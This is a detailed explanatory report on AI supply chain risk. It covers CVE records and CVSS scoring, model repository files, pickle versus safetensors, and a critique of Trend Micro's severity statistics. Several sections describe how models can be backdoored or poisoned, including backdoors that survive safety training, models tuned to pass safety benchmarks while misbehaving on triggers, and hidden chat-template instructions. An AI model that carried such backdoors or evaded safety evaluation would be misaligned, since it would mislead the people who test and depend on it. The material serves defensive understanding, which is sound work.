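# High and critical severity in AI supply chain vulnerabilities, and the risk of pre-trained models from untrusted sources

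## Vulnerability records, severity scores and model repositories

The AI supply chain consists of the third-party models, datasets, libraries and download sites that developers use to build AI systems. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro report that recorded flaws in this supply chain have high or critical severity scores more often than those in any other AI category. They also describe pre-trained models from untrusted sources as a systemic risk. These are models that one party trains and another reuses without being able to check their origin.

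The severity finding is based on public records of software flaws and the severity scores that analysts assign to them. The warning about pre-trained models concerns files that people download and open. The two overlap only partly, because a model file can be harmful even when no product has a flaw to record, and many recorded flaws in AI software do not involve a downloaded model.

### How a flaw gets a record and a score

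A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public record, with its own identifier, of one vulnerability in a product. The MITRE corporation maintains the list, which dates from 1999, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual process. Someone finds a flaw, for example in a library that reads model files, and reports it to an issuer (formally a CVE Numbering Authority), an organisation authorised to assign CVEs. The issuer decides whether the report describes one vulnerability, several or none. It can reserve an identifier while details are missing, or reject the request. The description must name the kind of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. A vendor who disagrees can dispute the record, which is then tagged as disputed.

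Issuers are vendors and researchers in many countries, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* each may assign CVEs only within a scope that the programme has approved and published. A large software company typically covers its own products. Much AI software comes from small projects that are not issuers, and MITRE acts as the issuer of last resort for those. It prefers that the supplier request the identifier, but it will accept a request from the discoverer if the supplier refuses or cannot be reached. The CVE list is therefore incomplete, because a flaw is recorded only if someone finds it and requests an identifier. A product with no CVEs may never have been examined.

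A CVE usually appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, within an hour of publication. NVD staff then add information to some of the records, which they call enrichment. They tag the references and assign a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list that includes deserialization of untrusted data, an important weakness for models. They supply a severity score if the record has none, and list the affected versions in a form that automated tools can match against an organisation's software. They use only public material, and a second team member checks the result.

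NIST used to score the severity of every submitted CVE, but it no longer routinely does so when the issuer has already provided a score. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024 even though they enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to CVEs that attackers are known to have exploited, and to CVEs in software that the federal government uses or that a US executive order defines as critical. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, though users can still ask NIST to process a particular record.

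An open-source AI library outside those priorities will therefore often have only the issuer's public score, or none, and the issuer may be the vendor of the flawed product. On its request form, MITRE describes CVSS information as helpful but does not require it. Scores were missing before the 2026 change too. When Girnus and colleagues queried their database that January, nearly half of the AI-related CVEs in it had no CVSS version 3 score.

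CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, whereas the score rates severity. CISA adds a CVE when there is reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy exists, and it sets a deadline for federal agencies to act. NIST aims to enrich these entries within one business day. A KEV entry is strong evidence of exploitation, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence of safety, because victims may not notice or disclose an attack, and an attack that needs no software flaw has no CVE to list.

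### What goes into a severity score

The usual severity score is the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that serves computer security incident teams, owns the system. An analyst scores a vulnerability by making eight judgements, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines.

| Base metric | What the analyst judges | Values, most severe first |
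|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How far away the attacker can be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether some other person has to act | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches resources under a different security authority, such as the machine outside a sandbox | Changed, unchanged |
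| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker obtains | High, low, none |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High, low, none |
| Availability | How far the attacker can deny others the use of the component | High, low, none |

These values allow 2,592 combinations, and a fixed formula turns each one into a score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector string, which lists the chosen values in abbreviated form, so that others can see how the score was reached. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and from 9.0 to 10.0 critical. For the Trend Micro claim, a severe flaw is one that scores 7.0 or more. Older records can be confusing because version 2.0 had no critical band, and its "high" band runs from 7.0 to 10.0, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*.

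The formula is fixed, but choosing its inputs takes judgment. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives two examples. In one, a stranger on the internet sends a web server a simple request and gets back the administrator's password. The analyst does not know whether the stranger can use the password anywhere, so counts only the loss of confidentiality, for a score of 7.5. In the other, someone with an ordinary account on a machine gets the same password from the operating system. That person can log in with it and do anything, so all three impacts are high and the score is 7.8. The flaw open to the whole internet scores slightly lower than the one that requires an account because of what the analyst could reasonably assume would happen next.

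Scores also cluster. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, examined 36,325 CVEs from 2024 for which the NVD had usable scores and weakness types. The most common critical score was 9.8, which applied to 10.5% of all the CVEs and roughly four in five of the 4,800 critical ones. The score cannot rank these CVEs against each other, and any two may have little in common beyond an analyst's view that a remote attacker could take over the vulnerable component without help.

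Loading a model means opening files, and flaws in software that opens files are awkward to score. Under FIRST's general rule, a flaw has a local attack vector if the victim must open a malicious document, however the document arrived. The standard example is a flaw in a PDF reader. For libraries, whose authors cannot know what other people will build with them, FIRST tells analysts to score the reasonable worst case. An analyst scoring a parsing flaw in an image library should therefore assume that some program will pass the library images from strangers, which makes the attack vector network, and that the program runs with high privileges. Each product that includes the library then needs its own score. The vector becomes local if the product reads only local files, and the score is 0 if the product never calls the faulty function.

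A library that loads models fits either description. An analyst who pictures a researcher opening a downloaded file will rate the attack vector as local and user interaction as required. One who pictures a server that fetches models automatically will choose network and none, which may put the vulnerability in a higher severity band. Such disagreements occur in practice. A NIST comparison of ratings for CVE-2024-45335 lists the attack vector as adjacent network in one column and local in the other, with an analyst's note that the vulnerable component parses the file locally. Dixit and colleagues also acknowledge that organisations can score the same vulnerability differently and that the NVD later revises its labels.

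None of the eight judgements concerns the likelihood of an attack. The analyst assumes that the attacker already knows about the flaw and that the victim has any particular configuration the attack needs (version 3.1 excludes unreasonable configurations, such as one with security features deliberately switched off). The base score also does not reflect how many people run the product or whether anyone has written a working exploit. CVSS has optional metrics for exploit code, fixes and the user's own environment, but organisations typically publish only the base score and leave the rest to the reader. FIRST revised the wording for version 3.1 because people were using base scores as if they measured risk, and it now states that a base score should not be used alone for this purpose. The practice stems partly from institutional rules such as the payment card industry's security standard, which,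 according to the FIRST guide, required merchants to show that their systems had no vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more.

A high share of severe flaws in a group therefore means that analysts expect a large part of the group to do serious damage if someone exploits them. The share does not measure how often anyone will exploit them.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps the ten-point scale but changes several inputs. It splits attack complexity, so that one metric covers defences the attacker must get around and a new one, attack requirements, covers circumstances such as a race between two processes that the attacker has to win. It drops the scope metric, and analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. User interaction gets a middle value, which could matter for models because running an application that calls a planted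 file counts as passive, while importing a file in some specific way counts as active. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the old optional metrics for fixes and for confidence in the report have also been removed. FIRST also wants every score labelled with the types of metrics used, so that CVSS-B means base metrics alone. The Trend Micro figures use version 3 scores.

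### What a user downloads, and what happens on opening it

People mostly get pre-trained models from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish or download models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes Hugging Face as the de facto hub for open-weight models, whose internal numbers, or weights, are free to download. Each model there is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a version history.

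The largest files in a model repository hold the weights, the numbers produced by training, which can number many billions in a language model. A small configuration file specifies the type of network and the size of its layers. The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into the pieces that the model processes. Chat models usually come with a chat template, a short piece of templating code that combines the messages of a conversation into a single text in the format the model requires. Some repositories also include Python code, generally because the standard libraries do not yet support the network's design.

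Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts (configuration, templates and code) from trained artefacts (weights). A competent person can read symbolic artefacts and work out what they do, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. A checksum can confirm that a file of weights arrived unaltered, but not that the publisher trained the model as claimed.

To use all this, a programmer typically writes a line or two naming the repository and leaves the rest to a loader, the library code that reads the files and builds the working model. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, the sequence is roughly this:

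1. The loader finds the repository on the hub, normally takes the latest version, and copies the files it needs to the user's machine.
2. It reads the configuration and picks the matching network design from its own code. If the configuration points to Python code in the repository instead, the loader can run that code, provided the user has switched on an option to trust it.
3. It builds an empty network of the right shape.
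4. It opens the weight files and puts each tensor (an array of numbers) in its place.
5. It builds the tokenizer from the tokenizer files, often in a separate call. The chat template runs later, whenever the application formats a conversation.

The publisher's Python code can run on the user's machine at the second step, with the same access as the user's own program. On a developer's machine, that may include passwords and cloud keys. The fourth step can be just as dangerous, though it looks like a plain transfer of numbers. It involves deserialization, the rebuilding of program objects from a stored file, and some file formats allow code to run during this process.

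Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the objects, and those instructions can import and call Python functions. This lets pickle restore almost any kind of object, but it also lets whoever writes the file choose what the machine that loads it will do. Python's developers warn in the documentation that people should unpickle only data they trust. PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, nonetheless used pickle for saved weights for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has by default accepted only tensors and a short list of approved types, although users can turn this restriction off.

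Cesarano and Monperrus describe a February 2024 disclosure of about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Such files may not lead to any CVEs. If a loader unpickles a file and the file runs code, pickle has worked as documented, and there is no defect to report. A CVE can be assigned when a loader was supposed to block such code and failed, or when a product unpickles files from untrusted sources where its users had no reason to expect it.

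Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as a replacement, leaves out the instructions. The file begins with a number that gives the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the tensors' values follow it. A loader only needs to copy these values into memory, so a correctly written one should not run code from the file, though testing is needed to show how much protection this gives in practice. The format covers only the weights. A publisher can put a safetensors file in the same repository as Python code or a chat template, and the weights themselves can come from a model that somebody has trained to misbehave.

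## What counts as supply chain risk in a third-party model

Security bodies agree that a downloaded model is part of the AI supply chain, but they disagree about what else is. Any count of supply chain vulnerabilities depends on the definition used, because only some definitions include poisoned datasets or flaws in graphics drivers.

### Four official definitions

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, has the broadest definition. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, one of ten entries in its 2025 list of the main risks to applications built on large language models, covers outdated software packages, pre-trained models with hidden flaws, and the shared online services that merge models or convert them between formats. It also covers problems that involve no attacker, such as restrictive dataset licences or a supplier that starts training on its customers' data. OWASP (2026)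 has since published a new edition, dated 3 August 2026. The new supply chain entry ranks fourth instead of third and includes third-party models, training data, adapters and model artefacts, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced in partnership with OWASP.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) take a much narrower view in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST. They acknowledge that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain and that these are critical, but they classify only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The taxonomy therefore covers a backdoor in a model's weights but not a bug in the code that opens the weight file. Its index lists only model poisoning under supply chain attacks.

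MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes supply chain risk in terms of what an attacker does. Its *AI Supply Chain Compromise* entry covers ways of getting into a system through the AI-specific parts of the supply chain: the hardware, the data and its labels, the AI software and the model itself. It excludes licence problems and careless data collection because they aren't attacks.

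National cyber agencies define AI supply chain risk nearly as broadly as OWASP does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published its guidance jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and revised it in March 2026. The guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

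All four sources treat poisoned training data as a danger, but they classify it differently. OWASP gives poisoning its own entry and refers to it from the supply chain entry. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) discusses data poisoning in its supply chain chapter but indexes it under attacks on availability and integrity. MITRE's *Data* category includes it as a supply chain risk, along with ordinary malware inside a dataset and labelling contractors whose labels an attacker has altered. The Australian guidance also includes data that is merely poor or biased, though it notes that this is not an intentional attack. The NIST taxonomy excludes such data for that reason.

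Sources also differ on hosted models, which a customer queries over the internet without receiving any files. OWASP focuses mainly on the operator's terms and privacy policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also counts weaknesses in the operator's own suppliers and the sharing of computing resources among customers. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* extends the supply chain to tools on remote servers that an AI agent calls while it works. The customer of a hosted model does not load any weights, so a crafted model file endangers the operator's machines first. The customer still depends on the model's behavior but has fewer ways to check it.

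MITRE's *Hardware* category lists specialised processors and embedded devices. The Australian guidance includes the drivers and firmware of AI accelerators, although it considers most hardware risks similar to those of conventional systems. OWASP's examples include data left in the memory of graphics processors and tampered firmware on shared cloud servers. The NIST taxonomy has no category for any of these risks.

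Two bodies can mean different things by the same label. The Australian Cyber Security Centre links most of its data and model risks to NIST's identifiers, and it assigns malicious code in saved model files to "part of" NIST's supply chain heading. But NIST's only entry under that heading is about models that someone has altered or trained to misbehave.

### Three kinds of risk in a downloaded model

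A downloaded model poses three kinds of risk to the person loading it, and official lists often don't distinguish them. In one OWASP scenario, for example, a compromised model "introduces malicious code, causing biased outputs". Code that runs on the user's machine and bias in the model's answers are separate problems, and removing one does not remove the other.

A loader flaw is a defect in the library that reads model files. The library's developers intended it to treat a file as harmless data, or to block anything dangerous in it, but a crafted file can get past that design. The developers are responsible for the defect, although an attacker still has to build the file and persuade a victim to load it. A corrected version of the library should make the same file harmless, and any product that includes the old version needs the correction too.

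A malicious artefact, such as a booby-trapped pickle file, is built to harm whoever opens it, and it can do so even when the software works as documented. The fault lies with the uploader, or with whoever took over the uploader's account. Deleting the file from the hub does not help people who have already loaded it. They have to assume that an intruder had the same access as their program, then look for whatever the intruder took or left behind. A library update helps only if the new version blocks code in such files from running, as PyTorch has done by default since version 2.6.

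Altered model behaviour causes harm through the model's output, even if the file loads safely and runs no malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues mention code-suggestion models that an attacker has poisoned to propose insecure code. It can be hard to say who is at fault, because the publisher may have deliberately trained a backdoor into the model, collected poisoned data in good faith, or started from someone else's model that already contained the backdoor.

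Nobody can patch such a model the way a developer patches a library. The user can discard it and return to one with a better-known history, or pay for fresh training. Further training on the suspect model is a doubtful remedy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights) and compression can reduce some poisoning, but in their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. A user who fine-tunes a suspect model has no easy way to tell whether it worked. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend designing the application as if the model were untrusted, so that a bad output can do only limited damage.

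Some cases involve more than one kind of risk. A file built to exploit a loader flaw is a malicious artefact, and a complete response means both fixing the library and removing the file. The Australian guidance describes another mixed case, in which an attacker hides pieces of malware among a model's weights. The model can still perform normally. This case belongs with malicious artefacts because the harm comes from running the reassembled malware, not from the model's answers.

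### Which risks receive CVEs

Of the three, only a loader flaw fits easily into the CVE system. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which issues CVEs for software in the Erlang family of languages, quotes the programme's official definition of a vulnerability: "A weakness in the computational logic found in software and hardware components". Exploiting the weakness must also damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A library that runs code from a file it was supposed to treat as data meets both conditions, so the flaw will normally get a CVE once someone reports it.

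Malicious uploads have been a problem for the CVE Program for years. In August 2018, a correspondent told the CVE Board that issuers were assigning more and more CVEs to malicious Ruby and JavaScript packages (CVE Program, 2018). One was for active-support, a Ruby package whose name differs by a hyphen from that of a popular genuine library. A CVE record for such a package describes the malware as a vulnerability, even though the backdoor is deliberate and not a mistake that its author might correct.

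Under two of the CVE Program's 2024 rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, issuers "MUST NOT" treat general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability, but "MAY" do so for a product that someone has modified to become malicious, for instance by inserting a backdoor. The programme's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* define "MUST NOT" as a prohibition and "MAY" as a matter of discretion.

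For models, this means that someone who opens a hub account and uploads a malicious model has published malicious code, which should not receive a CVE. If an intruder instead takes over an established developer's account and tampers with a widely used model, an issuer may assign a CVE, provided it accepts that the model is a product.

Issuers do use this discretion for ordinary software. CIRCL (2026) reproduces a CVE record, classified as "Embedded Malicious Code", for a tampered release from Rank Math, which makes add-ons for WordPress websites. The record covers only copies obtained during a period the vendor confirmed, because the version number alone does not show whether a copy has been tampered with. A tampered model could be hard to identify for the same reason, since its name and version label may match those of the clean copy.

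Altered model behaviour fits the CVE definition of a vulnerability least well. The weights are numbers, and the software that multiplies them works as intended, so it is hard to point to a weakness in computational logic. An issuer could perhaps treat a poisoned release of a well-known model as a product modified to become malicious. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation observes that the CVE programme deliberately avoids strict rules for many edge cases and relies on issuers' judgement. The case is even weaker for a model that its publisher trained to misbehave, since nobody modified it after release. Neither kind of model would normally have a CVE.

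Because of these rules, the share of supply chain CVEs that Girnus and colleagues report as severe can include flaws in loaders and other AI software, but it will miss most malicious uploads and altered models, however common they are. OWASP's new ranking may have a similar gap. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. If those databases mostly follow the CVE rules, they also under-record malicious uploads and altered models. Supply chain risk's fall from third place to fourth is therefore poor evidence that the risk has declined.

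### What each part of a model package can carry

A model repository contains files that do different things, and users often add parts from elsewhere. Common additions include adapters and dataset scripts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, and the most popular type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A dataset script is a program that comes with some datasets and downloads or prepares the data. Anyone who controls the publisher's account can change any file in the repository.

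| Part | Loader flaw | Malicious artefact | Altered model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A defect in reading the file, or in a filter meant to block code | Serious in pickle and other formats that can run code; much less so in safetensors | The main place for a backdoor |
| Configuration | Possible if the loader accepts a value without checking it | Can direct the loader to custom code | Wrong settings can distort or degrade the output |
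| Tokenizer | A defect in reading the file | Slight, unless it comes with its own code | Changed vocabulary entries alter the text that goes in or comes out |
| Chat template | Possible if the template engine fails to confine the template | Slight, as long as the engine confines it | Can add hidden instructions to every conversation |
| Custom code | Possible if the loader runs it without the user's permission | Serious: it has the same access as the user's program | Can change the model's calculations or its output |
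| Adapter | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | Can give a sound base model a backdoor |
| Dataset script | Possible if a library runs it without the user's permission | Serious, for the same reason as custom code | Can put poisoned data into later training |
| Library dependency | The usual location of the defect | A tampered release can run code on installation | Can change inputs or outputs without touching the model |
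| Publisher account | None | An intruder can replace any file with a harmful one | An intruder can substitute altered weights |

Someone can alter a model's behaviour in several ways without changing its weights, such as by adding one sentence to the chat template. A careful reader has a fair chance of noticing the added sentence, but no chance of noticing altered weights.

Adapters complicate any approval process built around the base model. According to OWASP, popular serving software such as vLLM can download an adapter and apply it to a model that is already in use. A company might test a base model and then attach an adapter from a different publisher, in which case its tests would not cover the modified model.

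Merging and conversion carry similar risks. A merged model combines the weights of several others, each with its own history, and OWASP warns that attackers can use merging to get around reviews. A conversion service rewrites a model in another format, often a safer one, but whoever controls the service can also change the model's contents. OWASP cites one such attack, published by the security company HiddenLayer.

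### What makes an origin untrusted

A familiar or unfamiliar name can mislead people about risk, though they often take "untrusted source" to mean an unfamiliar name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recounts that someone compromised a published AI library in 2024, and people who installed the package they intended to install unknowingly got cryptocurrency mining malware with it. Suppose a student with a new hub account had uploaded a small classifier, honestly trained on film reviews, as a safetensors file with no accompanying code. A cautious company judging by name would have made the mistake of accepting the library and rejecting the classifier.

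A provider's reputation still has some value. The Australian guidance calls using reputable providers a simple and effective way to reduce risk, while also advising organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. But reputation only partly establishes who published a model, and a user also needs to know whether the files are unchanged, how the publisher trained the model, and who can alter it later.

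Even the publisher's identity can be uncertain. OWASP points out that an attacker can take over a supplier's account or create a similar-looking one. In one of its scenarios, a developer withdraws a popular model and an attacker uploads a fake containing malware under the same name. The model card, the documentation page that accompanies most models, does little to confirm the publisher's identity, because whoever uploads the model also writes the card.

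A user can check whether a file is unchanged by comparing its checksum, or hash, with the one the publisher announced. A digital signature can also tie the file to the holder of a particular key. OWASP recommends both to make up for weak evidence of where models come from. Neither detects changes made before publication, as the Australian guidance notes, so a model backdoored by its own publisher will pass both checks. The agencies behind the guidance suggest reproducible builds as a stronger check, in which the developer releases the components and the user assembles the final model from them, but few users could afford to repeat the training of a large language model.

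The publisher may not fully know why a model behaves as it does. Developers of large models gather text and images from a vast number of websites, and some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the pages, so anyone who later downloads the dataset gets the attacker's material. They add that controlling a relatively small portion of the data may be enough for the attack to work. Testing the finished model is sensible but cannot prove it safe. OWASP describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model to score highly on safety benchmarks but misbehave on a few narrow triggers, which an evaluator would have to guess.

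A model can also change after an organisation approves it, because a loader normally fetches the latest version and the publisher can update it at any time. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes an attacker who publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious update. This works because organisations tend to examine a component most closely when first deciding whether to use it. MITRE's *Container Registry* describes a related attack on container images, which are bundles of software that may include a model. An intruder overwrites an image but keeps its name, and automated systems then fetch the replacement.

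The Australian guidance recommends keeping a register of approved versions and testing each new one before use. This stops a publisher from changing the files unnoticed, but it also delays legitimate corrections. Customers of a hosted model often cannot freeze the version unless the operator offers that option. Those who can't must rely mostly on contractual protections, such as the audit rights that the agencies suggest negotiating at the outset.

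## Vulnerability counts: how the supply chain share compares

Girnus and colleagues report that 46.5% of AI supply chain vulnerabilities are severe, the highest share of any AI category in their count. The category contains only 114 CVEs, 53 of them severe. Interpreting this share requires knowing how they treated CVEs without a score and how often flaws in other software are severe.

### The Trend Micro count

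Girnus and colleagues started with the 330,239 CVEs in Trend Micro's vulnerability database. They used keywords to find candidates, then had a language model check which ones concerned AI and which of eight categories they belonged to. This produced 6,086 AI-related CVEs disclosed between 2018 and 2025. A CVE can belong to several categories, so the category counts add up to 8,204.

| Category | What it covers | CVEs | Severe share |
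|---|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | Package managers, model registries, dependency management | 114 | 46.5% |
| LLM tools and applications | Software built around language models, such as Langflow and vLLM | 1,243 | 45.1% |
| Agentic AI | AI systems that act with some autonomy | 363 | 40.5% |
| AI model security | Software that serves, runs or validates models | 876 | 40.3% |
| MCP servers | Servers that give AI systems access to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol | 102 | 38.2% |
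| ML frameworks | Machine learning libraries and tools, such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and MLflow | 1,624 | 32.9% |
| AI data pipelines | Software that collects and prepares data | 755 | 27% |
| GPU and AI hardware | Mainly Nvidia drivers and related software | 3,127 | 18% |

The supply chain category is much narrower than the official definitions of AI supply chain risk. It covers software that distributes models and packages. The main libraries that open model files fall under ML frameworks, even though Girnus and colleagues describe the main risk in that category as supply chain compromise through model files that run embedded code. A flaw in PyTorch's loading function would therefore count towards the 32.9% for frameworks, and towards the 46.5% for supply chain only if the language model had also labelled it as supply chain.

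This weakens the link between the two halves of the Trend Micro claim. The 46.5% figure mostly concerns registries and package tools, and many harmful models never receive a CVE. Readers could easily mistake the figure for evidence supporting the warning about pre-trained models from untrusted sources, because the warning comes straight after it in the list of findings.

The count lists weakness types for only 664 of the AI CVEs. Of these, 38 (5.7%) involve deserialization of untrusted data, the type closest to model loading. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page that other people view, accounts for 62, and code injection for 45.

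Trend Micro sells security products, so it benefits commercially when AI looks dangerous. The arithmetic shows no sign that the company distorted the figures, and it published enough of them for outsiders to check. The classification is a more practical concern, because Girnus and colleagues list no error rate for the keyword filter or the language model, and in a category of 114 CVEs a few mislabelled ones can change the ranking.

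### CVEs without a score

Only 3,257 of the 6,086 AI CVEs had a CVSS version 3 score. Of these, 1,593 were severe, which is 48.9% of the scored CVEs and 26.2% of all AI CVEs. Girnus and colleagues give both percentages, but in one of their key findings they mistakenly describe 26.2% as the share of scored CVEs.

The denominator used for the eight categories is not stated. Judging from the published figures, it is most likely all the CVEs in each category, with unscored ones counted as not severe. In that case, about 2,454 of the 8,204 category entries are severe, an average of 30%. That is close to the 26.2% for all AI CVEs and far from the 48.9% for scored ones. The average would be slightly above 26.2% if severe CVEs tended to have slightly more category labels than the rest.

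The category shares are also all below 48.9%. If they were shares of scored CVEs, this would be possible only if the less severe CVEs had more category labels than the severe ones. The two smallest categories fit the inference exactly, since 53 of 114 is 46.5% and 39 of 102 is 38.2%. If the analysts had divided by some smaller number of scored CVEs, each of these matches would have had only about a one in ten chance.

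If the inference is right, a category's share depends partly on how many of its CVEs have scores. Suppose two categories have 1,000 CVEs each, and 48.9% of the scored CVEs in each are severe. If analysts have scored 950 CVEs in the first category and 370 in the second, the categories have 465 and 181 severe CVEs, and their published shares would be 46.5% and 18%. These match the table's shares for the supply chain and GPU hardware, but in this example the difference comes entirely from how many CVEs have been scored.

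The real figures must include some of this effect. If 18% of the GPU category is severe, it contains about 563 severe CVEs, and about 1,030 severe AI CVEs fall outside it. Every severe CVE has a score, so those 1,030 are among the 3,257 scored CVEs, which leaves at most about 2,230 scored CVEs in the GPU category. At least 900 GPU CVEs therefore have no score, and at least 25% of the scored ones are severe. In the supply chain category, at most 61 CVEs can lack a score, because the other 53 are severe.

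Missing scores seem to be most common in older records. Girnus and colleagues list one severe CVE among the 178 AI CVEs of 2018 and three among the 201 of 2019, compared with about 30% in both 2024 and 2025. AI software is unlikely to have had almost no serious flaws in 2018. NIST was still scoring every CVE submitted to it then, so scores for those records probably exist but are missing from Trend Micro's database. GPU and hardware flaws dominated the count from 2018 to 2020, while 78 of the 114 supply chain CVEs date from 2024 and 2025, which gives the supply chain category an advantage in the ranking.

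Missing scores could also be lowering the supply chain category's own severe share. If its CVEs were scored at the same rate as AI CVEs in general, 61 of the 114 would have scores, and the 53 severe ones would make up 87% of those. The published figures allow a severe share anywhere from 46.5% to 100% among the scored CVEs. They are not enough to determine whether the supply chain would still rank first if every category were measured on scored CVEs alone.

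### Whether the supply chain really ranks first

Even if the denominators were comparable, 114 CVEs would be too few for a precise percentage. Treating them as a sample of the supply chain flaws that people might have found and reported over the period gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 56% for 53 out of 114.

The supply chain category leads LLM tools by only 1.4 percentage points. It would have come second if analysts had scored two of its 53 severe CVEs just below the severe threshold. It would also fall to second if the language model had wrongly included three severe CVEs and they were removed. Its leads over agentic AI, model security and MCP servers are larger, at 6 to 8 points, but each is only a little over one standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the difference). Analysts usually want about two standard errors before they take a difference seriously.

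The supply chain share is 13.6 points higher than the share for ML frameworks, or about 2.8 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gaps with data pipelines and GPU hardware are larger. These calculations are approximate because some CVEs appear in more than one category. They also do not correct for missing scores, which could produce a large gap even if severity did not differ.

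The ranking also depends on the definition of the supply chain. If it includes the libraries that load models, the ML frameworks category could be counted as part of the supply chain. Ignoring overlap between the two categories, the combined category would have about 587 severe CVEs out of 1,738, or 34%, and would rank fifth of seven. Neither definition is wrong, but the supply chain has "the highest severe share of any AI category" only under the narrower one.

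### How severe are CVEs in general?

Almost half of scored AI CVEs are severe, a share similar to that for software in general. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a study of how language models are changing vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300,000 CVE records from a decade. They found that 46% of the scored CVEs of 2025 were severe, rising to 56% between July and October 2026. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work at NIST.

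The increase in the severe share doesn't come from a changing mix of issuers. Some issuers mainly handle browsers or operating systems, others mainly website add-ons, and the severity of what they report differs. If an issuer with many severe flaws publishes more, the overall share goes up even if every issuer's own share stays the same. Lbath and colleagues therefore recalculated the shares with the set of issuers fixed to that of 2025. The severe share still rose every year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and it reached 57% between July and October 2026.

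They suggest that language models and other new tools may be uncovering previously hidden severe flaws. The records are not enough to confirm or rule this out, because few of them name the tool that found the flaw. Records that credit an AI system made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026, and the share rated severe was about the same as for other records from the same issuers.

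GitHub's advisory database offers a closer comparison for AI libraries because its reviewed advisories cover the kind of open-source packages that AI developers use. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied security fixes that credited AI coding agents and compared them with a reference set of 13,199 other advisories, weighted to match the months in which the agent-assisted ones appeared. In the reference set, 50.3% of advisories were severe (39.4% high and 10.9% critical). Most of the weight falls on 2026, so this figure is most comparable to the later part of the CVE series.

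| Group | Period | Denominator | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain CVEs (Girnus and colleagues) | 2018–2025 | Apparently all CVEs, including unscored | 46.5% |
| All AI CVEs (Girnus and colleagues) | 2018–2025 | All CVEs, including unscored | 26.2% |
| All AI CVEs (Girnus and colleagues) | 2018–2025 | Scored CVEs only | 48.9% |
| CVEs in general (Lbath and colleagues) | 2025 | Scored CVEs only | 46% |
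| CVEs in general, same issuers (Lbath and colleagues) | July–October 2026 | Scored CVEs only | 57% |
| Reviewed GitHub advisories (Segal and colleagues) | Mostly 2026 | All advisories, nearly all scored | 50.3% |

The 48.9% for AI software as a whole is best compared with the general shares of 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, because about 60% of the AI CVEs date from those two years. AI flaws look slightly more severe than average. But the two studies took their scores from different sources (Lbath and colleagues used the issuer's score if there was one, then CISA's, then the NVD's), which alone could explain a difference of a few points.

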